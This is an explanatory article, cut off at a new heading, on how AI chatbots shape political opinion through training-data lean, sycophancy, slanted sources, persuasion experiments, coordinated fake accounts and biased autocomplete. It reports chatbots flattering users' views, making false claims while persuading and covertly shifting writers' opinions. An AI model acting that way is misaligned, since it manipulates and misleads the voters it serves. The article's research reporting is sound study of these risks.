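# How AI systems shape political opinion, and what happens when they disagree

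## How a chatbot can influence a political view

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Some people use chatbots to find out where a candidate stands or whether a proposed law would work, and the answers can change what they think. Political scientists and computer scientists study how large this change is, what causes it, and whether it draws the public towards a single view or drives opposing camps further apart.

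### How a language model is made

Developers first pre-train a model on web pages, books and other documents. At each step, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one), and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. After an enormous number of steps, the result is a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant because it may, for example, answer a question with three more questions.

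A model has a political lean if its answers on a given test tend towards one political side. It can pick up this lean in pre-training if the documents themselves lean. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three models whose makers publish it, and used other language models to sort the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. More than nine in ten were neutral. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every pre-training collection, by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1. When the researchers checked the sorting against human labels, they found it had missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so missed documents alone do not explain the imbalance.

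They then gave the models 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites, each in 72 versions and 30 times per version, and compared the answers with the stances in the documents. Across eight policy issues, the correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match, and most of the base models already showed the pattern. Eight is a small number of issues, and a correlation does not prove that the documents caused the answers. But the three collections contain much the same stances even though they do not overlap, which suggests that the stances come from the web at large more than from any one company's selection.

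Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations. In preference training, the developer then collects pairs of answers with the better one marked, and the algorithm makes answers of the preferred kind more probable. A political lean can enter through the examples, the tastes of the people who rate the answers, or the guidelines the company gives them. Ceron and colleagues could inspect the post-training data for only one model. Political documents were rarer in that data than in the pre-training text but more lopsided, with 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the example conversations and 4.5 in the preference data.

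Researchers disagree about which stage of training matters more. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, Rozado (2025) measured models in four ways. He found base models at or slightly left of the centre and chatbots clearly further left. The models are now old, and Rozado notes that base models often answer incoherently, which could hide a lean.

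Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested seven small models for national bias, each in a base version and a post-trained version. They described clashes between two countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were nearly neutral. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to even on China, but after post-training the odds in China's favour were about 18 to 1. Post-training moved the answers towards the maker's country or region in six of the seven model families, though chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in eight. Bladon and Bent also concede that base models may have preferences that their question format does not reveal.

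*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), which uses another measure, reports a biased share of 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2% after preference training and 51.5% after a further stage. The results are compatible if pre-training leaves a mild lean that post-training then strengthens or redirects, but nobody has yet shown this for left-right bias in the large commercial systems.

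A chatbot's answers can also acquire a political slant after training, in two ways. The operator usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before the user's first message and that the user normally does not see. Changing it takes almost no effort and has an immediate effect, so a single added sentence can slant every answer. Many chatbots also search the web and add the pages they find to the model's input. The slant of the answer then depends partly on who wrote those pages and how the search engine ranked them.

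### Four routes of influence

One of the statements Ceron and colleagues used was about free childcare for all parents for at least three days a week. Suppose a voter asks a chatbot whether the state should pay for this.

A chatbot influences political views most directly when it has been instructed to persuade. For example, a campaign for free childcare might set up a chatbot and instruct it in the system prompt to win users over. The chatbot then argues for the scheme, and if a voter objects to the cost, it points to the taxes that working parents will pay. The campaign intends this influence, but the voter may have no way of knowing that.

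A chatbot can also slant an answer without anyone intending it. It might list four benefits of a scheme and one drawback, or call the scheme an investment where an opponent would call it spending, and every sentence could still be true. In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), a reporter describes asking Claude about a campaign-finance measure on the California ballot. Claude gave plenty of useful information but summed the measure up as giving candidates more funding choices. The reporter, who had covered the subject for years, thought it was really about the influence of big money. This is one journalist's judgement of one answer, and any judgement of slant depends on someone deciding what a fair summary would have contained.

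Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to what it infers the user wants to hear. If the voter mentions that nursery fees take half her salary, she reads mostly about the benefits of free childcare, while her neighbour, who introduces himself as a taxpayer without children, reads mostly about the cost. Preference training probably contributes, because people tend to rate answers higher when the answers agree with them. David Rand, a professor at Cornell University, told Marketplace that he gives his chatbot a standing instruction to put accuracy before what he wants to hear, and that its responses change, though he offered no test of this. Sycophancy is also easy to miss in an audit (a systematic test of a model's answers by people outside the company that made it) if the auditors ask every question in the same neutral voice.

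Finally, a chatbot can influence a political view through its choice of sources. If it searches the web and the top result belongs to a federation of nursery owners, its answer may reproduce the page accurately but present the federation's case as research. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (NPR, 2026) describes a similar case before the American midterm elections of November 2026. NPR's journalists asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. The answer listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site that looked like a local newspaper and had published 16 stories, all about McCann. VisionHeight, a digital security firm, has identified 37 such websites, which mostly promote Democrats. NPR could not find out who runs them.

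A reader who opens the source a chatbot cites has a chance of noticing where the answer differs from it. In *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, 9% of respondents in 27 markets used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original. Fewer than half of the people who use chatbots for news therefore say they regularly open the source.

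### How researchers measure influence

Comparing people who use chatbots with people who do not would be misleading, because the two groups differ to begin with. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) found that among American workers early in 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans reported using AI frequently at work. The gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant after Bloom and Makridis controlled for education, and it reversed when they added occupation and industry. The raw figures alone could be mistaken for evidence that using AI makes people Democrats.

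Random assignment avoids the problem. An experimenter recruits, say, 2,000 people and lets chance decide who discusses childcare with a chatbot and who goes into the comparison group, which might chat with the same program about gardening. Chance spreads age, schooling and party loyalty about evenly over both groups, and more evenly the larger they are. Afterwards everyone marks their support for free childcare on a scale from 0 (wholly against) to 100 (wholly in favour). The persuasion effect is the difference between the two averages:

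persuasion effect = average of the chatbot group − average of the comparison group

The measured effect of a chatbot conversation about childcare depends on what the experiment compares it with. A comparison with a chat about gardening measures the whole effect of the conversation, while a comparison with a leaflet containing the same arguments measures only what the chatbot adds to the leaflet. To isolate the effect of a slant, the experimenter has to compare a slanted chatbot with a balanced one. Asking participants the questions again some weeks later shows how much of the effect has lasted.

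A shift of 4 points on such a scale does not necessarily change 4 per cent of the votes. For example, 100 voters in a referendum on free childcare might each vote yes if they score above 50. Without the conversation, 40 opponents score 20, 10 waverers score 48 and 50 supporters score 80, which gives an average of 52.8 and 50 yes votes.

| Effect of the conversation | Average mark | Change in average | Yes votes |
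|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation about childcare | 52.8 | – | 50 |
| Everyone moves up 4 points | 56.8 | +4 | 60 |
| Only the supporters move, up 8 points | 56.8 | +4 | 50 |
| Supporters move up 8, opponents down 10 | 52.8 | 0 | 50 |

The same 4-point shift in the average can produce ten extra votes or none, depending on who moves and how close they already were to changing their vote. Opinion on childcare would predict votes for a candidate even less well, since voters would also consider many other issues. The bottom row of the table shows the pattern that sycophancy might produce. The average stays the same while the gap between supporters and opponents grows from 60 points to 78, so an experimenter who reported only the average would find no effect.

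### How many people ask

The effect on a country also depends on how many people have such conversations. General use of chatbots is now common. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% used them daily. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries, six of which have figures from earlier years. In those six, 51% of people now use generative AI every week, according to *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), a summary by one of the researchers.

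News accounts for a small part of this. Simon puts weekly use of AI for news in the six countries at 9%, up from 3% in 2024. The US figure is 12%, as the Portuguese business newspaper ECO reported in *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026). Results vary with the wording of the question. In February, 13% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they used chatbots to get news, but when Pew had asked how often they did so in August 2025, only 2% answered "often" and 7% "sometimes". In the Reuters Institute's larger international survey, 10% used chatbots weekly for news, but only 1% called them their main source. Use was higher on the far left (16%) and the far right (15%), which the institute attributes to these groups' greater interest in news.

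A similar minority uses chatbots for election information. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports that 8% of 5,273 adults surveyed in mid-October were using them to learn about the midterms. Ceron and colleagues cite an estimate of around 13% of eligible voters for the 2024 British election. Most of these American users wanted to know where the candidates stood, and four in ten, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote. It is less clear whether they got any. Marketplace's reporter wrote that the popular models will not give such suggestions, while NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes chatbots that supplied lists of candidates to vote for.

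These figures leave out people who read a model's answer without seeking one. In a Pew Research Center survey, six in ten American adults said they read the AI summaries above search results. A voter who looks up a ballot measure may read a slanted summary there without thinking of it as a conversation with a chatbot.

### One shared lean, or rival systems for rival camps

Rozado sets out two opposite fears that observers have about this influence. If most systems lean the same way, the people who consult them may drift towards the same opinions, reducing the variety of what people say or believe (homogenisation). If systems come to differ in their politics, people may choose the one that agrees with them (political sorting) and grow more extreme as they use it. Rozado adds that even a shared lean could divide the public, into those who trust AI and those who regard it as a tool of manipulation.

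There is some evidence for each fear. A shared lean is plausible because separate training collections contain similar stances, and because 44% of American adults use ChatGPT while no other chatbot reaches more than 24%. But Bladon and Bent's results suggest that post-training can make different makers' models diverge politically, whether or not the makers intend it. Rozado notes that training a model further towards the left or the right is fairly cheap.

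Pew's figures for separate brands also suggest that any sorting would be incomplete. They add up to 116% of adults, although only 49% use chatbots at all, so the average user has more than two. Someone with two chatbots can see them disagree, and Rand recommends putting the same question to several models, comparing the answers and asking about the differences. The surveys do not show how many people do this with political questions.

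The obvious remedies for uniformity and political sorting conflict. A wide choice of chatbots with different politics would ease the fear of uniformity, but it would also let people sort themselves by choosing chatbots that share their views. A common standard of neutrality would make such sorting harder but increase the fear of uniformity, and somebody would have to decide what counts as neutral.

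## Chatbots instructed to persuade voters

Deliberate persuasion is the easiest kind of chatbot influence to study because the experimenter writes the system prompt and so knows which way the chatbot will push. In December 2025, two research teams that shared several members simultaneously published large experiments of this kind, one in *Nature* and the other in *Science*. Much of the work that followed in 2026 builds on those papers or disputes part of them.

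### Three elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, ran much the same experiment around the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. Participants marked their preference between the two leading candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, where in the American version 0 stood for Kamala Harris and 100 for Donald Trump. They were then randomly assigned a chatbot that argued for one of the two. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the paper, report that in the American experiment participant and chatbot exchanged three rounds of messages, and that the chatbot was instructed to stay respectful, keep to facts and fit its arguments to the participant's political preferences. Afterwards the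 participant marked the scale again. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI and, according to Nature Asia (2025), that it would try to persuade them.

More than 2,300 Americans took part, about two months before the vote. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that a chatbot that argued for Harris on policy moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift is roughly four times the effect of adverts that researchers tested during the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. In Canada and Poland the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points, which David Rand, a senior author of both papers, called "a shockingly large effect". Perhaps Americans' opinions of two such famous candidates were harder to shift. A smaller experiment in Massachusetts fits that explanation.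 About 500 people discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which fewer people presumably hold firm views, and the effects passed 10 points.

Lin and colleagues also asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day.

| Election | Participants | Chatbot argued for | Gain in stated votes (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | over 2,300 | Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
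| | | Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| | | Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| | | Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

Each gain compares people who talked to one candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the rival's, so it combines the effects of both. The shifts were smaller when measured against participants' own answers before the conversation. Harris gained 2.1 percentage points from her chatbot and Trump 1.4 from his, while in Canada Carney gained 5.0 and Poilievre 7.2. The American vote figures also come from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance. A referee who read an earlier version, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, had objected that a committed voter who slides from 100 to 98 has not conceded much. The American figures still go some way towards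 answering that objection, because some people did change their stated vote.

The American chatbots also affected how likely participants said they were to vote. The pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 2.2 points compared with the pro-Harris chatbot, which did about the same for Harris supporters. Neither discouraged the other candidate's supporters from voting. The researchers found no significant effect of this kind in Canada, and in Poland only the pro-Trzaskowski chatbot produced one. The typical participant had already put the likelihood at or close to 100%, which left little room for an increase.

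When the researchers contacted the American participants again a month later, about a third of the shift in preference remained.

To find out why the conversations worked, Lin and colleagues classified the chatbots' messages by 27 rhetorical strategies. Supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success. They then tested this in Canada and Poland by forbidding some chatbots to use facts and evidence. Waldron reports that these chatbots became far less persuasive. But the ban clearly affected stated votes only for Poilievre, whose gain over the conversation fell from 7.2 points to 2.5. The difference was not significant for Carney or the two Polish candidates.

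Lin and colleagues checked the chatbots' claims with an AI model whose judgements they had compared with those of professional fact-checkers. Most claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots that promoted the right-leaning candidate made more false ones, although every chatbot had instructions to be truthful. Gordon Pennycook, another senior author, likens this to the repeated finding that social media users on the right share more inaccurate information than those on the left. If the models learned from such material, the claims they had learned in support of right-leaning candidates may have been less accurate.

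### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports on more than 91,000 conversations that almost 77,000 participants in Britain held with 19 language models about 707 political issues.

To find the effect of size, the researchers compared models built with different amounts of computing power, from small ones that anyone can download to the leading commercial ones. Every tenfold increase in computing power increased persuasion by about 1.6 points. For prompting, they defined eight persuasive strategies and randomly assigned which one a model followed. The most effective strategy was to supply as much information as possible, which beat a plain instruction to persuade by 2.26 points. For post-training, they compared ordinary models with versions given extra training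 in persuasion. Some of these versions learned from examples of effective persuasion, while others used a second model that predicted which reply would persuade most.

Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and prompting by up to 27%. These gains are relative, so a conversation that moved people by 10 points would move them by about 15 after a 51% increase. Personalisation, or fitting the argument to what the model knows about the person, mattered less than either. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with earlier models in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In their experiments, neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a single generic message.

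These results therefore give little support to the fear that AI will find each voter's psychological weak spot. But post-training is available to people who could never afford to build a large model. A campaign could download a small model and train it to persuade, and the safeguards in commercial chatbots would not prevent this. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the combined effect of all the methods at 16 points on average and 26 points among people who initially disagreed.

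They also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that raised persuasion lowered accuracy. Rand suspects that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them. On this account, the false claims result from the volume of claims and are not what persuades people. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, he likewise denies that lies are more compelling than truth. He also told Waldron that an argument made only of accurate claims can mislead by what it leaves out, which counting false statements would not detect.

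### Against debaters and canvassers

A chatbot that persuades better than an advert might still lose to a good human campaigner, who can reply to objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten British policy questions. Participants exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether it was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. In most groups of human persuaders, the best could win up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the policy questions.

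| Persuaders | Preparation | Persuasion effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | none | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | a week's notice of the issues, and typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
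| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | two further 4-hour sessions with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| Six AI models from four companies | a prompt to supply information | about 13 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, reread their old conversations with a record of how far each one had shifted the other person's opinion, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasion effect rose by one point, which could be due to chance. Of the 275 people who took part in the first two studies, none had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

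The AI did lose its advantage when the researchers limited it to messages of human length, delivered at human speed. It then performed exactly as well as the coached debaters. Elite debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each one, while the AI without these limits wrote 294 words almost instantly. With the limits, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and participants rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion.

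Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer several possible reasons why the number of claims matters. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include one that a given person finds convincing. People may also take the sheer number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, which would be worrying because they would not be judging the arguments themselves. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, but one result points toward the last. Participants were almost completely unable to detect falsehood, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had practically no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up.

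The best evidence that information is what makes the AI persuasive comes from the slowed-down AI. This evidence is not conclusive, because slowing the AI down changed the length of the messages, the waiting time and the number of claims together.

### Campaign videos, and a dispute about facts

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with real campaign material. In August 2025 they randomly assigned 12,988 Americans to one of two issues. On the first, whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower university fees that states charge their residents, some participants watched a video of 30 to 60 seconds and others talked to a chatbot that made the same case. The video raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3 on average. On the second issue, a higher minimum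 wage, a technical fault left the video screen blank, so the researchers estimated the video's effect by adjusting a figure from an earlier experiment to the new participants. The estimate was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

The chatbots persuaded voters more than video did, but they also had more time to do it. A video takes a minute at most, while the typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. Video may have been more persuasive per minute of a voter's attention.

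A second experiment in November tested newer models from four companies on 6,157 people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of participants, OpenAI's GPT-5 15.6%, Google's Gemini 3 14.7% and xAI's Grok 4 11.8%. The margins of error on these averages overlap, though Claude also came first and Grok last on most of the separate comparisons. The companies' ordinary models did this without special training. Across both experiments, Chen and colleagues noted only one conversation in which a chatbot declined to take a side, when Claude set out both sides of the argument instead.

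Their results also cast doubt on the importance of facts. Chen and colleagues reused the information prompt that had worked best in the *Science* study and found no overall benefit. It helped Claude and Grok somewhat but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. They also had another model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Using sources and numbers was not associated with opinion change, while calls to action, such as a suggestion to ring a state representative, had the strongest association. Lin and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with explicit calls to vote among the less persuasive strategies in their conversations.

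The findings may conflict partly because rating how prominent sources are in a conversation is different from counting claims. A chatbot may also suggest phoning a representative because the person has already been persuaded, and Chen and colleagues warn against reading these associations as causes. They also criticise the test that forbade chatbots to use facts, because a model under such a ban may argue worse in every respect. The fairest reading is that making many claims usually helps a chatbot change opinions, but that telling a model to supply facts can backfire if it already has a more effective way of arguing.

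### From opinions to actions

Campaigns want people to vote, give money or sign petitions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade people to sign real petitions. The study involved 14,779 British adults and eight petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could go to a separate website and sign with their name and email address. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. In the first experiment, people who had talked to a persuading chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral. In the second, which used new strategies, the difference was 19.7 points.

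Surprisingly, the combinations of model and conversation type that changed opinions most in the first experiment did not produce the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations, the correlation between opinion change and signatures was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Both estimates are uncertain because they come from so few data points. By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.05 from 15 points is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5.

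The comparison of strategies is firmer evidence. Telling the chatbot to supply information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions in both experiments, but in the second it was the worst of the eight at producing signatures (16.2 points). Having the chatbot ask people to plan when and how they would act did better (21.2), and letting it mix all the techniques did best (23.7). Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in their American results, where chatbots persuaded opponents but raised intended turnout only among supporters.

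Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also compared how AI and human persuaders affect what people do. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. Each participant talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6 and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give away. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers normally speak to people, but here they had to type and could not paste in prepared text. Donating a few pence from a bonus just received is also very different from voting.

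In September 2026 the same researchers contacted everyone again. Of those who had discussed policy, 2,782 answered, typically ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A test with a new £1 bonus found no lasting effect on giving. It is remarkable that a 15-minute typed conversation still had any effect after ten months, but a campaign that held such conversations in the winter would have lost most of the benefit by an autumn election.

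### From an experiment to an election

Vargiu and Nai put the effect of ordinary political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. The chatbot figures are several times larger, but there are several reasons not to assume the same effect across an electorate.

The researchers paid the participants, and people who take surveys for money read what appears on the screen and answer it. In most of these studies, nothing else competed for their attention. One of *Nature*'s referees also suspected that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot are more open to new arguments than those who would refuse. In a real campaign, voters also hear from the other side, from friends and from the news, and can close the window at any time.

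Payment matters for the cost as well. What a campaign needs to know is the price of one extra vote:

cost per extra vote = cost of one conversation ÷ share of conversations that change a vote

If a campaign paid people £12 an hour, as the British expert study did, a 14-minute conversation would cost £2.80, excluding computing. Harris's chatbot gained her 2.1 stated votes per hundred conversations, so one extra vote would take about 47 conversations and cost around £130. With Carney's gain of 5.0, it would cost about £56. If two-thirds of the change faded in a month, as the American shift in preference did, the Harris figure would rise to almost £400. These are illustrations, not estimates of a real campaign's budget, because they treat stated votes as real ones and nobody knows what voters would accept for their time. They do show that the price depends much more on getting people to talk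 than on the quality of the argument.

Rand calls getting people to engage with such a chatbot a high bar. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say that exposure varies far more between pieces of digital content than persuasiveness does, so a mediocre message with a huge audience can persuade more people than a brilliant one that few see. Campaigns could start the conversations by text message. They already send billions of texts in an election cycle, some through platforms that let a volunteer converse with the voter, and an AI could take the volunteer's place. Voters who consult a general-purpose chatbot start the conversation themselves, but only a small minority do so about elections, and the campaign does not control that chatbot's instructions.

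Voters may also resent chatbots that try to persuade them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a description of a planned campaign contact. The descriptions varied in whether the contact would inform or persuade, and whether it would come from a human or an AI chatbot. In both countries, people judged the AI version less acceptable and less beneficial, saw it as a greater threat to their freedom to form an opinion, trusted the organisation behind it less and were readier to avoid future contact. They reacted similarly to contact that was openly meant to persuade. The paper does not report that AI consistently reduced willingness to take part. Because participants judged only a description, the experiment does not show how they would behave when a message arrived.

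If two opposing campaigns had equally good chatbots and reached equally many voters, their gains would largely cancel, although many individuals would have changed their minds. In the American experiment, the difference between the two candidates' gains was small enough to be due to chance. Nobody has shown what happens when the same voter hears from both sides, and each of Lin and colleagues' participants talked to only one. Campaigns may not have equal access to chatbots, though. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues expect rich campaigns and states to benefit first, but think small charities and activists who cannot pay for professional persuaders could also gain. They argue that if everyone gets access, influence will pass to the companies that build the models, which can decide what positions their systems argue for.

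### Warnings that weaken the effect

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had some participants read a short warning before talking with a persuasive chatbot. It explained that language models can sound confident while being wrong, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed housing policy or one of 15 standard survey questions about politics. The warning cut the change in opinion by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 59%. This was a modest reduction of about 2 points on the housing scale and a little over 3 points on the other topics. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue had no detectable additional effect. The warning did not significantly lower people's trust in AI in general.

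The paper has not been peer reviewed, and participants read the warning immediately before the conversation, when they were most likely to remember it. Warnings failed in another experiment, described in the next section, in which a biased AI helped people write. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and their views still shifted, so this knowledge evidently gives only partial protection.

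An accusation of party bias has a comparable effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician of that party, and facts about Altman's political donations or statements. It reduced persuasion by 28%, and the share of people who gave up their belief altogether fell from 34% to 22%. People who had read about the bias wrote more in the conversation and argued back.

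A milder message in the same experiment, which told people that AI systems in general can be biased and are not a final authority, had no effect. Orchinik and Rand's general warning did work, probably because it told people about a motive. People seem to disregard a warning that a machine makes mistakes, but they start to resist when they learn that it may be working for somebody, or for the other party.

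Such resistance is not always good. In this experiment, ChatGPT had instructions to stay truthful and argued for the economists' consensus, so the accusation of bias made people more resistant to a correction. It also lowered their trust in chatbots and their willingness to let one challenge their views again. Politicians who attack AI systems as partisan could therefore make people less receptive to accurate information as well as propaganda, and to the conversations that researchers have designed to reduce hostility between partisans.

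### Coordinated fake accounts

A warning helps only if the reader knows, or at least suspects, that the other party is a machine. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025), by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, which Orchinik and Rand cite, deals with the case in which the reader does not. A swarm is a large group of AI-run accounts that pose as separate people and act together. Rand, Pennycook and Christopher Summerfield, who all worked on the persuasion experiments, also co-wrote this paper. A swarm would avoid the main obstacles that a campaign chatbot faces. It would not have to get anyone to start a conversation, because people on social media are already talking, and it would not provoke the dislike that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured, because nobody would know that an AI was involved.

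The evidence for the danger is indirect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way conversations with the public. According to research they cite, AI also writes a growing share of social media posts, including in political forums. In their own experiment, an AI persuaded people who had not been told what they were talking to. But each person talked to a single persuader for a quarter of an hour, and the other conversation experiments were also one-on-one, though their lengths varied. A swarm might have a larger effect, since twenty strangers who seem to agree can make an opinion look common. But the effect might also be smaller, since people scroll past most posts in seconds and the AI limited to short messages lost its advantage over human debaters.

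## Writing help and summaries that carry a slant

An AI system can change people's political views while helping them write an email or summarising a strike from a century ago, even though they did not ask for political advice. Researchers have tested this mainly with autocomplete, which suggests the next words as a person types, and with factual summaries. In both cases, users see no warning that the text favours one side, and most do not notice that it does.

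### Autocomplete that takes a side

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first large experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others had an assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Whenever they paused, it suggested a continuation in grey letters, which they could accept with the tab key. For one group, the software added a hidden instruction to the model's input to explain why social media was good. For the other group, the hidden instruction was to explain why it was bad.

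People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the unassisted group to argue in any given sentence that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them called it good for society, compared with 35% of the unassisted group. The critical assistant shifted opinion by a similar amount in the other direction, so the slant must have mattered, not just the presence of an assistant. But the experiment covered only one topic, chosen partly because few people hold entrenched views on it, and the researchers did not ask participants for their opinions before they started writing.

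A group led from Cornell University, including several of the same researchers, then studied more political questions. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues), published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

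In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing. A second group wrote unaided. A third read a list of the model's arguments before writing, but had no autocomplete. Everyone then answered a question about testing, placed among unrelated ones so that they would not guess the study's purpose. Answers ranged from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 meaning "not sure".

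The autocomplete group ended nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the unaided group. That would be roughly 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, about the same effect the AI models had by arguing openly in the British debating experiment. The comparison is rough because the topics and participants were different. The list of arguments had a weaker effect than autocomplete.

About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of the suggested words, yet their opinions shifted too. Since these people chose not to accept suggestions, they may have differed from the control group to begin with, but that probably makes the finding stronger. In the 2023 experiment, participants who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so the people who refused every suggestion about testing probably started out further from the AI's view than the average participant.

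The second experiment removed some of this doubt by measuring opinions weeks before the writing task. The 1,097 participants each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied the suggestions, which leaned left on some topics and right on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant answering whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view", and the assistant completed the sentence by saying that it should be, because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Participants who received suggestions moved from their earlier answers towards the AI's position, while the control group did not. About three-quarters of them called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most disagreed that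 the assistant had influenced them.

### Accurate summaries with a slant

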